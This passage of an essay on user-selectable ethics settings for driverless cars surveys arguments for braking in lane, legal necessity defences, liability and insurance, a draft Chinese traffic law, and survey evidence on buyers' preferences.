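| (c) Several pedestrians ahead, a wall to the side | The pedestrians | The pedestrians |
| (d) A stationary truck ahead, several pedestrians on the pavement | The passenger | The pedestrians |

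In the three standard accidents, the braking car kills at least as many people as the selfish one, and in case (a) it kills more. It kills fewer only in situations like (d), where a selfish car would leave its lane and hit several people to save its passenger. Bracanović's claim that cars without settings would cause fewer deaths than cars with selfish settings therefore depends on how often each kind of situation occurs, and he gives no figures for this.

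The table also shows that a car without a life-and-death rule isn't neutral, since in the tunnel it always protects its passenger rather than the child. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) notes that routine choices such as following distance also allocate risk. Defenders of user settings warn that learned driving software will make such choices if nobody instructs it.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, explain how this can happen without any moral reasoning in the machine. They imagine a coffee machine that takes no orders and serves coffee as its program dictates. People eventually notice that it serves young men and never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but people can still see the result as discrimination. Despite their chapter's title, they think designers must include some rule for cases in which a machine can't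 satisfy everyone's claim to safety.

A car can thus satisfy Bracanović's definition in a narrow sense. The rule "brake and stay in lane" does not depend on who or how many people are in the road, so the car does not compare lives. But engineers choose that rule and can predict who will usually benefit from it.

Random choice is another way to avoid ranking people. *Philosophical and Legal Approach to Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles* (Rafiee, Wu and Sattar, 2023) proposes randomising decisions in certain dilemmas. With five people on one side and one on the other, a lottery that gave each side an equal chance would cause three deaths on average, compared with one under a rule that minimises deaths. Such a lottery would also resemble Harris's survival lottery, so Bracanović would be unlikely to welcome it.

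### Braking as the default

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, bases the case for braking in lane on how tyres work, which is a better reason than the wish to avoid a moral choice. Tyres grip best while they are rolling and lose much of that grip once they slide. Braking and steering share the same limited grip, so a car that swerves has to brake less or risk a skid.

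A rough calculation with invented figures shows the effect. A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, has 8 metres left before a collision. Its speed *v* at impact follows from its initial speed *u*, its deceleration *a* and the distance *d*:

*v*² = *u*² − 2*ad*

If the car uses all its grip to brake at 8 metres per second squared, it is travelling at about 29 km/h on impact. If steering reduces the braking to 6 metres per second squared, the car hits whatever is at the same distance in its new path at about 35 km/h. At these speeds, small differences greatly affect the risk of death. Davnall cites a study that found a pedestrian's risk of death to be more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30.

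A skid can also turn the car sideways. According to figures Davnall quotes, a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact is 3 per cent from the front and 25 per cent from the side.

Swerving might still be worthwhile if the car could reliably predict that it would hit far fewer people. Davnall doubts that it could. Sensors at street level can't detect who is standing behind whom, and pedestrians may leap into the path of a swerving car because its movement is harder to predict than braking in a straight line.

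Davnall limits the conclusion to collisions involving one vehicle. If a truck is coming head-on, braking does little to soften the impact, and mounting a low kerb before stopping may be safer. Hard braking can also be the worse choice when a truck is following too closely and the object ahead is only a loose tarpaulin.

Hölzer, who also favours braking by default, recommends it only "until such uncertainties can be adequately managed". To justify a swerve, a car would have to estimate the extra risk of swerving, including the risk of rolling over if it leaves the road. Better sensors could therefore weaken the case for braking, but the limits of tyre grip would remain.

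Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives a moral argument that would hold even with better sensors. In one of his cases, seven adults are waiting at the roadside. The first runs clear of the car's lane, five follow too late and end up in front of the car, and the seventh stays on the pavement. Hardly anyone thinks the car should mount the pavement and kill the seventh person to save the five. Lawlor's explanation is that the pavement is a *safe space*, which a car may not enter if that puts someone there at risk, even to save more lives.

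He extends this protection to the first runner, who is where she is allowed to be. If cars swerved to save the larger group, she would die because those five people misjudged the traffic. He also counts the inside of the car as a safe space because its passenger has done nothing wrong, so the car must not drive off a cliff to spare pedestrians. Kauppinen drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts, because the passenger chose an activity that endangers others.

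Lawlor's principle becomes hard to accept when the risks are very unequal. In another of his cases, a truck appears in front of a car carrying five people. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90 per cent chance of a collision that would give each of them a 40 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement faces a 1 per cent chance of death. Staying in lane means 1.8 expected deaths (0.9 × 0.4 × 5), and swerving means 0.01. Lawlor would forbid the swerve. He would allow one only if the risk it imposed were negligible, which he takes to mean far below 1 per cent.

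He compares this with a doctor who could save five patients by subjecting a healthy man, without his consent, to a procedure with a 1 per cent risk of killing him. Medical ethics clearly forbids that. But the healthy man isn't taking part in a system of shared risks, while most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. They would have good reason to accept a 1 per cent risk as pedestrians in return for such a large reduction in their risk as passengers.

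Lawlor replies that a ban on swerving gives careful people more control over their own safety and may encourage others to be careful. He adds that it is not irrational to reject a rule on moral grounds, even if the rule would serve one's own interests.

Public sympathy for braking may come from a bias in how people judge accidents. In an experiment in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), participants knew whether a driverless car's action had led to a collision. A collision hardly changed their judgement of a car that had stayed in its lane, but they judged a car that had swerved much more harshly if it hit something. Carmakers so have a reason to prefer braking even when swerving would be safer.

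### A legal default with limited choice

Formosa's compromise draws on work on *choice architecture*, the way designers present options, including how many there are, their order, and which one applies if a person does nothing. For example, a pension scheme usually has more members if an employer enrols staff unless they object than if it waits for them to sign up, though staff have the same choice either way.

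People keep default settings partly because changing them takes effort and they put it off. Many also treat a default as a recommendation from someone who knows more than they do. With an ethical knob, most users would also never face a situation where harm is unavoidable, so they would have no occasion to reconsider the setting.

Because of this inertia, a hybrid scheme might keep both safety and autonomy. In the earlier illustration with Johanna, the average risk was 1 unit if every car minimised deaths and 5 if every car was selfish. If the law made minimising deaths the default and one user in ten switched to the selfish setting, the average would be 1.4 units. Gogoll and Müller's collective problem would remain, but it would be much smaller, and anyone who cared strongly could still choose another setting.

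However, the scheme is safe partly because most people don't use the freedom it gives them. Millar's objection to unexplained defaults applies here too. The law could answer this objection by making every new user confirm or change the setting, but the default would then have less influence, and more users might choose to protect themselves. A legislature would have to decide how much safety to risk to make users choose more deliberately.

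A cap on selfishness would make safety depend less on inertia, because it would also bind the users who changed the default.

### Where the limits would lie

Settings that discriminate by race or gender are the clearest candidates for a ban. Even people who favour personal settings would have regulators forbid discriminatory ones, and German law already bars cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics. The best argument for letting users put their own lives first is their autonomy over those lives. That argument does not support an instruction to hit men rather than women, which gives the user no protection.

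The ban would sacrifice little at present because, as Hölzer notes, current systems cannot reliably detect gender, age or social status. It would also leave much unequal treatment in place. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and a car may be worse at recognising people who are underrepresented in its training data. To correct this, engineers have to label people by category, such as skin tone, and compare the results. A law that stopped a car's developers from recording such categories at all could hide the discrimination it was meant to prevent.

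Age is a harder case than race or gender. Evans and colleagues mention that a designer might adopt a rule of always putting the safety of child pedestrians before that of passengers. Many parents would probably choose that setting, but a strict ban on distinguishing people by age would forbid it. A legislature that wanted to allow limited choice would have to say whether protecting children is an exception or is wrong in the same way as discriminating by race or gender.

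The limits could also exclude life-and-death choices. France's pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) came close to this in an opinion it adopted in April 2021. The opinion, *Ethical Issues Regarding “Autonomous Vehicles”* (2022), recommends that private and shared cars offer only "predetermined standardized and certified driving modes" when they drive themselves. The committee discussed unavoidable accidents but made no recommendation about them.

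Such a law could give each side much of what it wants. Every car would brake in its lane in an emergency, and its user could choose among certified modes that differed in speed, following distance or how readily the car lets others merge. Bracanović would get a car that never compares lives. Gogoll and Müller would get a uniform response to emergencies, though not the one that minimises deaths. Defenders of user choice would get user control over everyday driving decisions, which come up far more often than emergencies.

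Users would lose the choice Millar wanted for Steve in the tunnel. Lawlor forbids swerves that impose risks on others, but a lone passenger who has asked the car to hit the wall puts only himself at risk, provided nobody else is nearby. Bracanović's rule would still exclude the setting, because the setting would make the car put the child's life ahead of Steve's.

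## Who is responsible when the user has chosen

A user who chooses how a car behaves in an emergency may also be held responsible for what it does. The knob's designers count this as an advantage, because some choices are legally excusable for a driver but might not be for a programmer. Critics think the user would take on a serious legal risk and the company could still be sued.

### A driver, a programmer and a passenger

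Contissa and colleagues compare how the law would treat each of the three standard accidents if the car had a human driver, a fixed program or a knob. They assume that the human driver did nothing to create the danger.

In case (a), the car can either stay on course and hit several pedestrians or swerve and hit one passer-by. "The Ethical Knob" argues that the driver may stay on course, because the law condemns deliberately causing a death more than letting deaths happen. In cases (b) and (c), the driver can avoid hitting pedestrians only by dying. A driver who stays on course can plead necessity, even in case (c), where several pedestrians die to save the driver.

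The programmer is in a weaker position in each case. In case (a), programming the car to stay on course is a deliberate decision to let the larger group die, so the programmer can't claim merely to have failed to act. In case (b), the answer depends on whether the country's law accepts a plea of necessity from someone who was not in danger. If it does not, both possible programs are doubtful because each picks arbitrarily between two lives, and the company would have no clearly lawful way to program a car for the tunnel. In case (c), they think no jurisdiction would accept a program that kills many people rather than one.

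| Case | A driver stays on course | A programmer makes the car stay on course | A passenger's setting makes the car stay on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Several pedestrians or one passer-by | Justified as letting die | Doubtful | Does not arise: the car minimises deaths at every setting |
| (b) One pedestrian or the passenger | Necessity applies | Depends on the country | Necessity may apply |
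| (c) Several pedestrians or the passenger | Necessity applies | Unlawful everywhere | Necessity may apply |

The claim that case (c) has the same answer everywhere is too strong. Germany's 2021 act does not require saving the larger number, and Kirchmair criticises it for not addressing such dilemmas. A German programmer could at least argue that a car that brakes without leaving its lane breaks no rule.

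### Why a driver may have the defence and a programmer may not

The *state-of-necessity defence* protects someone who causes harm to avert a danger. Its details vary between countries, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements. The defendant must face a present danger of serious bodily harm that they did not voluntarily cause and cannot avoid in any other way, and the harm they do must be proportionate to that danger.

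A driver heading for the tunnel wall is in danger, but a programmer at a desk is an outsider, and whether an outsider may kill one person to save another is much more controversial. Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who argues that the law does not generally allow this and therefore rejects cars that minimise deaths. He hoped that legal doctrine could produce agreement among people with different moral principles. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* argues that his answer does not produce that agreement.

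The knob moves the decision from the programmer to the passenger. Contissa and colleagues think the passenger may have the defence that the programmer lacks, because the passenger would be in the car during a crash and chose the setting knowing that their own life could be at stake.

Even a driver's defence is weaker than the comparison suggests. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat him, and rejected their plea of necessity. German law separates a *justification*, which makes an act lawful, from an *excuse*, which leaves the act unlawful but spares the person punishment. Section 34 of the criminal code justifies harm only when the interest protected substantially outweighs the one damaged, and one life never outweighs another in this sense. Section 35 excuses people who act to save themselves, a relative or someone else close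 to them. The driver at the tunnel could at most be excused under Section 35.

An excuse is personal, so it would not protect everyone who chooses or supplies the egoistic setting. A parent who chose it for a child travelling alone might be excused, but an employer who chose it for staff probably would not be. A user's excuse would not automatically cover the company that supplied the setting, which would have helped bring about an act that the law still considers wrong.

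### A present danger and an earlier choice

The defence requires a present danger, but the user chooses the setting in advance. Mitsch (2018) raises this problem for programmers in *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, a lecture on German criminal law. Nobody is in danger while the programmer works, so writing the program averts no danger, and it creates one for the people the car will later steer towards.

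Mitsch also finds difficulties in the other conditions of the necessity defence. Companies and regulators could avoid all these crashes by keeping autonomous cars off the road. He does not recommend this, but says that anyone who relies on the defence has to explain why that alternative is not available. The defendant must also act because they perceive a real danger, and a programmer has only imagined dangers in mind.

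A passenger who controls the knob has much the same problems. Suppose a user selects the egoistic setting at home in March, and the car kills a pedestrian in October. When the user chose the setting, they were in no danger, perceived none, and could have taken the train instead.

A defender of the knob could reply that the court should look at October, when the passenger was in mortal danger, but Contissa and colleagues also rely on the deliberate choice in March. In case (a), they say that choosing in advance removes the difference between acting and omitting, so the passenger cannot claim that the car merely let the pedestrians die. Their argument for necessity in cases (b) and (c) depends on the danger in October.

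A legal system could combine the two by treating the choice as deliberate while still taking account of the danger the user had foreseen. This would extend the defence, though, because one common reason for excusing a driver is that people in terror for their lives can't be expected to sacrifice themselves. A user choosing a setting in advance is under no such pressure. Contissa and colleagues are right to say only that the defence "may apply".

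Mitsch thinks the doctrine of *permitted risk* could give the programmer another defence in these cases. Under this doctrine, people who take proper care in a dangerous but socially accepted activity do not commit a crime when it occasionally causes harm. Other German lawyers reject this solution. If Mitsch is right, companies could lawfully program cars without a knob, and shifting the choice to passengers would lose much of its legal advantage.

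Altruistic settings are easier to defend. Mitsch argues that a person's consent can justify injuring them, and that even when they die, consent and necessity together may justify the act. If Steve is alone in his car and has set it to hit the wall rather than a child, the company can point to his consent, whereas it would have no consent from the child if the car went straight. Steve's consent would not cover any passengers, so an altruistic setting could expose him to a charge if they died.

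### When the danger to the passenger is small

Contissa and colleagues test the defence with the knob at 0.99, where passengers value their own lives 99 times as much as a stranger's. At that setting, the car will take an action certain to kill someone outside rather than one with a 2 per cent risk of killing its passenger.

In 98 out of 100 such situations, swerving would have killed nobody. A hundred cars with this setting would kill 100 people, while impartial cars would be expected to kill two. That is hard to call proportionate, and Contissa and colleagues question how far the defence could still apply.

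The defence is also hard to apply because it compares one act with one danger, but a setting covers every crash the car might have. If the same passenger had met the child at the tunnel, with one death certain either way, the car would have done what many frightened drivers do. A court might excuse the passenger there and convict them in the 2 per cent case, even though they made the same choice. Two users with identical settings could receive very different sentences because of the crashes they happened to have.

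A limit on the knob would reduce this luck. When one passenger's risk conflicts with one pedestrian's, a limit of 0.75 means the car never imposes more than three times as much risk on the pedestrian as it spares the passenger. The legal test of proportionality would then be built into the control, and users would know before they set off which choices were lawful. The legislature would still have to decide whether a ratio of three to one is proportionate.

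### Compensation and insurance

Contissa and colleagues note that necessity would exclude the passenger's criminal liability, but that the pedestrian or the family could still claim damages from the passenger.

In Germany, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even when not at fault, and victims can claim directly from the compulsory insurer. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Under such a system, a pedestrian's compensation need not depend on anybody's ethics setting, although the setting might affect who ultimately pays. A robotaxi passenger is not the keeper, so their choice of ethics setting could increase what the fleet company pays.

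Contissa and colleagues expect selfish settings to raise the cost of third-party insurance, because such settings make the car more likely to harm someone outside it. They suggest a higher premium or more limited coverage. The higher premium seems better, because limited coverage could leave the victim without full compensation if the user had little money.

However, a surcharge might not change many people's behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year one selfish car in a million kills somebody whom an impartial car would have spared, and that each death leads to a €2 million claim. The extra expected cost is €2 per car per year. Few people who want the selfish setting would give it up to save €2. The surcharge could be much larger if selfish settings affected ordinary driving as well as rare crashes.

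An altruistic setting should make third-party insurance cheaper, but might increase claims on the passenger's own life insurance. Insurers would have to know the knob's setting to price either policy, and some users would rather keep that setting private.

### Lin's objections

Lin starts with a dilemma for the company. If it programs a car to swerve away from five people and kill one, the company has killed that person. If it lets the car continue, people can blame it for ignoring five deaths it could have prevented. An ethics setting seems to offer a way out, since the customer makes the choice.

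Lin argues that someone hit by the car could still sue the company for creating an algorithm that made her a target, and for letting the customer run it when people like her would predictably be its victims. He imagines settings that save hybrid cars over petrol-hungry trucks, insured cars over uninsured ones, or rich people over poor people. A company that offered such choices could hardly blame its customers for using them. Lin thinks the same argument may apply to a setting that puts the user first, and asks whether self-love is much different from "hatred or indifference toward others".

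Contissa and colleagues partly agree. They say that a manufacturer whose knob permits an unlawful choice would be liable along with the passenger, but would otherwise have no more liability than the maker of a conventional car. Lin's argument also applies to lawful settings, because their victims may be just as predictable. A company could answer that it offered only settings the law allowed. This defence would help most where the law had approved a specific range of settings, although complying with safety rules doesn't always protect a manufacturer from a claim for damages.

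Lin's other objection is that the customer might become solely responsible for an injury or death. He thinks any foreseen injury from a setting may be premeditated, because a user who puts their own life first knows the car will target others in a crash where somebody must be hit. He writes, "We mean for that to happen", and says this premeditation is the difference between manslaughter and murder. A human driver who makes the same choice in a split second might have an excuse.

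This probably overstates the user's guilt. Someone who chooses the egoistic setting wants to survive, would be glad if the pedestrian escaped, and foresees only a very small chance that anyone will die. Choosing it is closer to knowingly risking other people's lives than to planning a killing, though at an extreme setting it could still be a serious offence. A setting that singled out a group would be closer to what Lin describes, because hitting members of that group would be part of the instruction.

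Hot Air's *You should have a say in your robot car's code of ethics* (2014), published about two weeks after Lin's article, accepts that settings could bring complicated new lawsuits against users and manufacturers, much as informed consent did in medicine. It suggests changing the law so that a company's failure to get the user's consent on a deeply moral question would count as a product defect. A carmaker might then face claims whether it offers the egoistic setting or leaves it out.

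Lin suggests that legislatures could limit manufacturers' liability, as they do for makers of vaccines. He also suggests that regulators could set ethical standards if industry can't. Either approach would weaken manufacturers' reason to pass the decision to their customers.

### A draft Chinese law on automated driving

A draft law in China would assign responsibility according to whether a person or the automated system is driving. On 25 August 2026, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress began considering a revision of the road traffic safety law that includes a chapter on automated cars. 武 (2026), in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*, reports that the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations while automated driving is active. The ordinary rules would still apply when it is switched off, and to cars that have only driver assistance.

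*China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) presents the change as deciding who is responsible for crashes as well as violations. The provision that 武 describes covers only violations, so it would not by itself decide who compensates an injured pedestrian. China's 2023 rules for trials of automated cars had already placed the main responsibility for accidents on the organisation using the vehicles, and required at least 5 million yuan of liability insurance for Level 3 and Level 4 cars.

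Under the proposed rule, responsibility depends on whether the system is active, not on which setting the user has chosen. If a user picked a mode that followed other cars too closely, the manufacturer would still be responsible for the violation. Manufacturers would therefore have good reason to remove any setting that might make a car break a traffic rule. With driver assistance, the person at the wheel remains responsible, and drivers have been fined while using Tesla's system.

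The effect on the ethical knob would be smaller, because a car can brake in its own lane and kill a child who has fallen in front of it without committing a traffic violation. The proposal would also leave room for disputes about timing. 武 notes concern in the industry about systems that switch themselves off just before a crash.

### Whether a setting closes the responsibility gap

Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja welcome the responsibility that Lin fears. They argue that ethics settings narrow the *responsibility gap*, which arises when a harm was controllable but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

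The Ethical Knob illustrates the gap in responsibility with a town where lightning is rare and lightning rods are very expensive. The town decides not to require them, and lightning later kills people in an unprotected building. A rod would have prevented the deaths, but the builder followed the rules, the town's decision was sensible on the evidence, and no rod malfunctioned. In the paper's view, autonomous devices could cause similar harms if society allowed companies to sell them without considering their moral effects. Programmers would have met every requirement, and users would have had no control.

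New safety features can create new duties. Once bicycle helmets existed, manufacturers became responsible for making them safe and riders for wearing them. Similarly, manufacturers would be responsible for providing ethics settings and users for the settings they chose. With an autonomous weapon, the operator or commander who chose the setting would be responsible for the intended effects.

The lightning example shows that a gap is not always a failure. If the town's decision was reasonable, the survivors may need help more than they need someone to blame. A mandatory setting could also close the gap, because the legislature would be responsible for the rule and the manufacturer for following it. The argument therefore supports having some ethics setting more than it supports letting users choose it.

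Users can be responsible only for what they control, and the knob gives them control over one weight in a calculation. They do not choose the situation or the car's risk estimates, and they cannot foresee most of the crashes their setting will govern. Mitsch imagines a car that must hit either a four-year-old child or the child's mother, who is desperately signalling to it to hit her instead. A human driver could understand her, but he thinks the car almost certainly could not. In another case, a man at the roadside is pointing a gun at someone, and the car cannot tell whether he is a robber or a police officer making an arrest. A user who has told the car to put its passenger first has not considered either case, but the car will act on that instruction in both.

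A person can be responsible for a general instruction without foreseeing every result. Someone who lets a dangerous dog run loose does not need to know whom it will bite to be responsible. A user who knowingly chooses to value their life 99 times as much as a stranger's is likewise responsible for exposing strangers to the resulting risk. It is much harder to say that the user decided the mother's fate.

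Users also gain control through experience. Someone whose car is set to let others merge sees the effect every day and can change the setting if the delays become annoying. But a user may first see the effect of a crash setting when somebody dies. Users therefore have the best control over the choices with the lowest stakes. Those who never change the default have made no active choice, and blaming them for it would mostly protect whoever chose the default.

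The user is also only one of many people involved. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *Responsibility, Habit, and Control*, divides responsibility for autonomous systems among developers, operators, regulators and the system itself. The system is responsible only for carrying out its task and is not a moral agent. She warns that people may feel less accountable when a decision passes through several systems, and recommends recording how each system reached its decisions.

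A car with an ethical knob would have to record its setting, its risk estimates and what it would have done at other lawful settings. If the car hit and killed a pedestrian and would have done so at every lawful setting, the user's choice made no difference to the death. If the setting mattered only because a risk estimate was wrong, much of the responsibility should return to the manufacturer.

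## What people say they want and what they would buy

Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma suggests that letting users choose their car's settings would lead to more deaths, but that choice could also save lives if people would otherwise refuse to buy safer cars. Which effect is larger depends on what people would buy, and most of the evidence on that comes from surveys.

### Approving of a car and buying it

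Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with 1,928 participants in the United States. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked for the most moral way to program a car, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. Science in the Classroom reprints the paper with annotations as *Driving on autopilot*.

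Approval of the sacrifice depended heavily on how many pedestrians it would save. When it would save only one, as in the tunnel case, average approval was 23 per cent.

Participants were much less keen to own a car that minimised casualties. In the third survey, they rated how likely they would be to buy each of two cars, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that minimised casualties even if this meant sacrificing the participant and a relative riding along. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several programs. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as one to buy.

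Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was also below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 21 if the government required it to minimise casualties and 59 if it did not. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that these answers come from the very beginning of a public debate and may change. The 59 also does not show support for an ethical knob, since the manufacturer of an unregulated car might choose the setting instead.

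They conclude that regulation may be necessary but could backfire by delaying the switch to safer cars.

### The utility paradox in the UK and Japan

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) named this possibility the *utility paradox* in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. A rule designed to minimise deaths in each crash may increase deaths overall, because fewer people buy the cars that follow it. They wanted to know whether offering a choice of settings would avoid the problem.

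Their UK survey, in April and May 2021, produced 186 valid responses, and their Japanese survey, between December 2021 and January 2022, produced 346. Respondents first read that driverless cars would reduce accidents by an estimated 90 to 94 per cent but would need programming in advance for any collision. They then imagined that in ten years such cars would cost no more than ordinary ones and, before seeing any specific settings, said how likely they would be to buy one.

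Next they learned that a car could be set to save the most lives, its occupants, or pedestrians, and chose a setting for their own car. They could also leave the matter to chance, but few did. Fewer than a quarter of respondents in either country picked the selfish setting, which saves the occupants. In the UK, 45.7 per cent chose to save the most lives, 23.4 per cent chose occupants, and the same share chose pedestrians. In Japan, 56.9 per cent chose pedestrians, 24.6 per cent the most lives, and 15.6 per cent occupants.

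These preferences shifted easily. When respondents imagined a young relative who would often ride in the car, the share choosing to save occupants rose to 57 per cent in the UK and 40.2 per cent in Japan. When the relative would often be a pedestrian, the share choosing to save pedestrians rose to 50 per cent in the UK and 74.3 per cent in Japan. In real families, the same child is often both a passenger and a pedestrian on the same day.

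The respondents then had to suppose that every driverless car followed the same rule. The table compares their answers with those to the first question, counting anyone who answered above 4 on a 7-point scale as likely to buy.

| Share likely to buy a driverless car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any specific settings | 74% | 82% |
| If every car had to save its occupants | 47% | – |
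| If every car had to save pedestrians | – | 60% |
| Under at least one of the three rules | 77% | 79% |

A rule that every car must save the most lives did no better. In the UK, it scored an average of about 4.1 out of 7, almost the same as saving occupants. In Japan, it scored 4.17, well below the 4.77 for saving pedestrians.

Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that a personal setting would produce the highest uptake. They infer this, since they never asked how likely people would be to buy a car with a choice of settings. They compare answers about the mandatory rules with answers to the first question, which people were asked before reading about the three settings. Some of the fall from 74 to 47 per cent may come from reading in detail about whom a car might save or kill. A knob would not undo that, and might make it worse by reminding buyers of the problem.

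The last row of the table is a better estimate. It follows from their finding that 23.1 per cent of UK and 21.1 per cent of Japanese respondents would not buy under any of the rules. If everyone could have a rule they found acceptable, about three quarters would buy. But respondents answered on the assumption that all other cars would follow the same rule. Someone happy to own a car that saves pedestrians when every other car does too might feel differently if other owners could set their cars to save occupants.

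Most of the gain would come from offering just two settings. In the UK, 67.8 per cent would buy if they could choose between saving occupants and saving the most lives. In Japan, 72.3 per cent would buy if the choice were between saving pedestrians and saving occupants. Both pairs include the occupants-first setting, which German and EU rules appear to forbid, so a choice that complied with those rules might attract fewer buyers.

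In a final test, respondents chose between pairs of cars with different settings, priced at £15,000, £19,000 or £23,000, or the equivalent in yen. For the average UK respondent, switching from a car that saved the most lives to one that saved occupants was as unwelcome as paying about £3,170 more, and switching to one that saved pedestrians was as unwelcome as paying £10,700 more. The £10,700 figure is larger than the £8,000 gap between the lowest and highest prices, so it depends on a statistical model and is only a rough guide. The average Japanese respondent valued a switch from saving the most lives to saving pedestrians at £4,180, but found a switch to saving occupants as unwelcome as paying £6,470 more.

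The average respondent in both countries preferred saving the most lives to saving occupants, but 65 people in the UK and 105 in Japan had the opposite preference, so any single rule would disappoint a large minority.

Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that the Japanese preference for pedestrians may reflect communitarian values, lower car ownership, or news coverage of elderly drivers hitting people, but they did not test these explanations. The preference fits the results of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected almost 40 million decisions about driverless-car crashes. Respondents in its "Eastern" group of countries, which includes Japan, cared more about sparing pedestrians than respondents in its "Western" group did, and less about saving the larger number.

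### How much extra uptake would be enough

Suppose human-driven cars cause 100 deaths a year per million cars, driverless cars with a mandatory death-minimising setting cause 10, and half of all drivers switch to driverless cars under the mandatory rule. Deaths a year per million cars are then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55.

Now let users choose. Some pick selfish settings, so deaths per million driverless cars rise from 10 to *d*, but the share of drivers who switch also rises, to *u*. Deaths per million cars are now

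100(1 − *u*) + *du* = 100 − *u*(100 − *d*)

This is lower than 55 if *u* is greater than 45 / (100 − *d*).

| Deaths per million driverless cars with user choice | Increase over the mandatory setting | Uptake needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 per cent | 50.6 per cent |
| 15 | 50 per cent | 52.9 per cent |
| 20 | 100 per cent | 56.3 per cent |
| 40 | 300 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 55 | 450 per cent | 100 per cent |

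Even if selfish settings doubled deaths from 10 to 20 per million driverless cars, user choice would save lives overall as long as it raised uptake from 50 to a little over 56 per cent. Conventional cars cause 100 deaths per million, so each switch to a driverless car would prevent many more deaths than a selfish setting would add.

The result depends on driverless cars being much safer. If they caused 80 deaths per million instead of 10, the overall figure under the mandatory rule would be 90. If their rate then rose by only 10 per cent, to 88, uptake would have to reach 83 per cent to break even.

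It also depends on many people still driving themselves. If 95 per cent of drivers would switch even under the mandatory rule, deaths would be 14.5 per million. User choice would lead to 15 deaths per million driverless cars, so the toll would be higher even if everyone switched. Takaguchi and colleagues therefore suggest that governments might allow personal settings at first and make one setting mandatory once driverless cars have largely replaced the others. The government would then have to take a popular control away from people who had bought their cars partly because of it.

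The total also doesn't show who dies. Suppose 20 of the 100 deaths from human-driven cars are pedestrians, as are 2 of the 10 from driverless cars, and that selfish settings add five deaths to the driverless figure, all of them pedestrians. If choice raises uptake from 50 to 60 per cent, total deaths fall from 55 to 49 per million cars, but pedestrian deaths rise from 11 to 12.2. Pedestrian deaths would fall below 11 only if uptake passed about 69 per cent. Takaguchi and colleagues argue that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose whichever policy saves the most lives, which in this example is user choice. Someone who never rides in a car could still object that this policy makes others safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

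Subsidies could also raise uptake without giving buyers a choice of settings. Takaguchi and colleagues estimate that a subsidy of about £4,000 might persuade Japanese buyers to accept cars that save the most lives. The utility paradox is therefore an argument against imposing a rule without also encouraging people to buy the cars.

### How selfish buyers are

The poll Bracanović cites is weak evidence that personal settings would be mostly selfish. He takes its finding, that 64 per cent would sacrifice a child, from a later article by Millar, but the poll was first reported in Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014). Just over 110 readers of a robotics website chose to take part, 93 men and 20 women, so the 64 per cent amounts to about seventy people.

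The question was also narrower than the summary suggests, since readers imagined themselves as the passenger in Millar's tunnel case and said how the car should react. Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) gives their reasons. Among those who wanted the car to go straight, only some gave selfish reasons. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was that the child was at fault for being there. Another 20 per cent thought a car should always put its passenger first, and 13 per cent preferred their own lives. A further 13 per cent anticipated the utility paradox, arguing that fewer people would buy cars that didn't protect them and that society would be worse off.

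The same readers disagreed about who should decide. Among them, 44 per cent chose the passenger, 33 per cent chose lawmakers, and 12 per cent chose manufacturers or designers. This gives some support to Millar's view that designers lack the authority to decide, but the sample is too small and unusual for us to conclude much about the public.

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik question whether the gap between approving of a car and buying it is as firm as Bonnefon and colleagues found. They point out that the earlier surveys put participants only in the passenger's seat, although car buyers are pedestrians too. In their first experiment, 300 people read about a car heading for ten pedestrians. Some read that they were the passenger, and others that they could be the passenger or one of the pedestrians. Everyone then divided an imaginary £50,000 between a car that would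 swerve and kill its passenger and one that would stay on course.

When participants had both roles in mind, the gap disappeared. They judged the swerving car more moral and were also willing to spend more on it.

This is good evidence that the earlier wording exaggerated the conflict, but it doesn't show that people would buy self-sacrificing cars. Buying one doesn't change how other people's cars behave, so people who are reminded of both roles have more reason to vote for a rule that covers every car than to buy a self-sacrificing car themselves.

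Evidence from China is mixed. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) surveyed 460 people there and found that more than half were reluctant to buy a car with an "egoism" algorithm, which puts the owner first. Takaguchi and colleagues cite another study, whose 580 Chinese participants preferred to buy cars that protect their occupants and would pay more for them.

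### What dilemma surveys leave out

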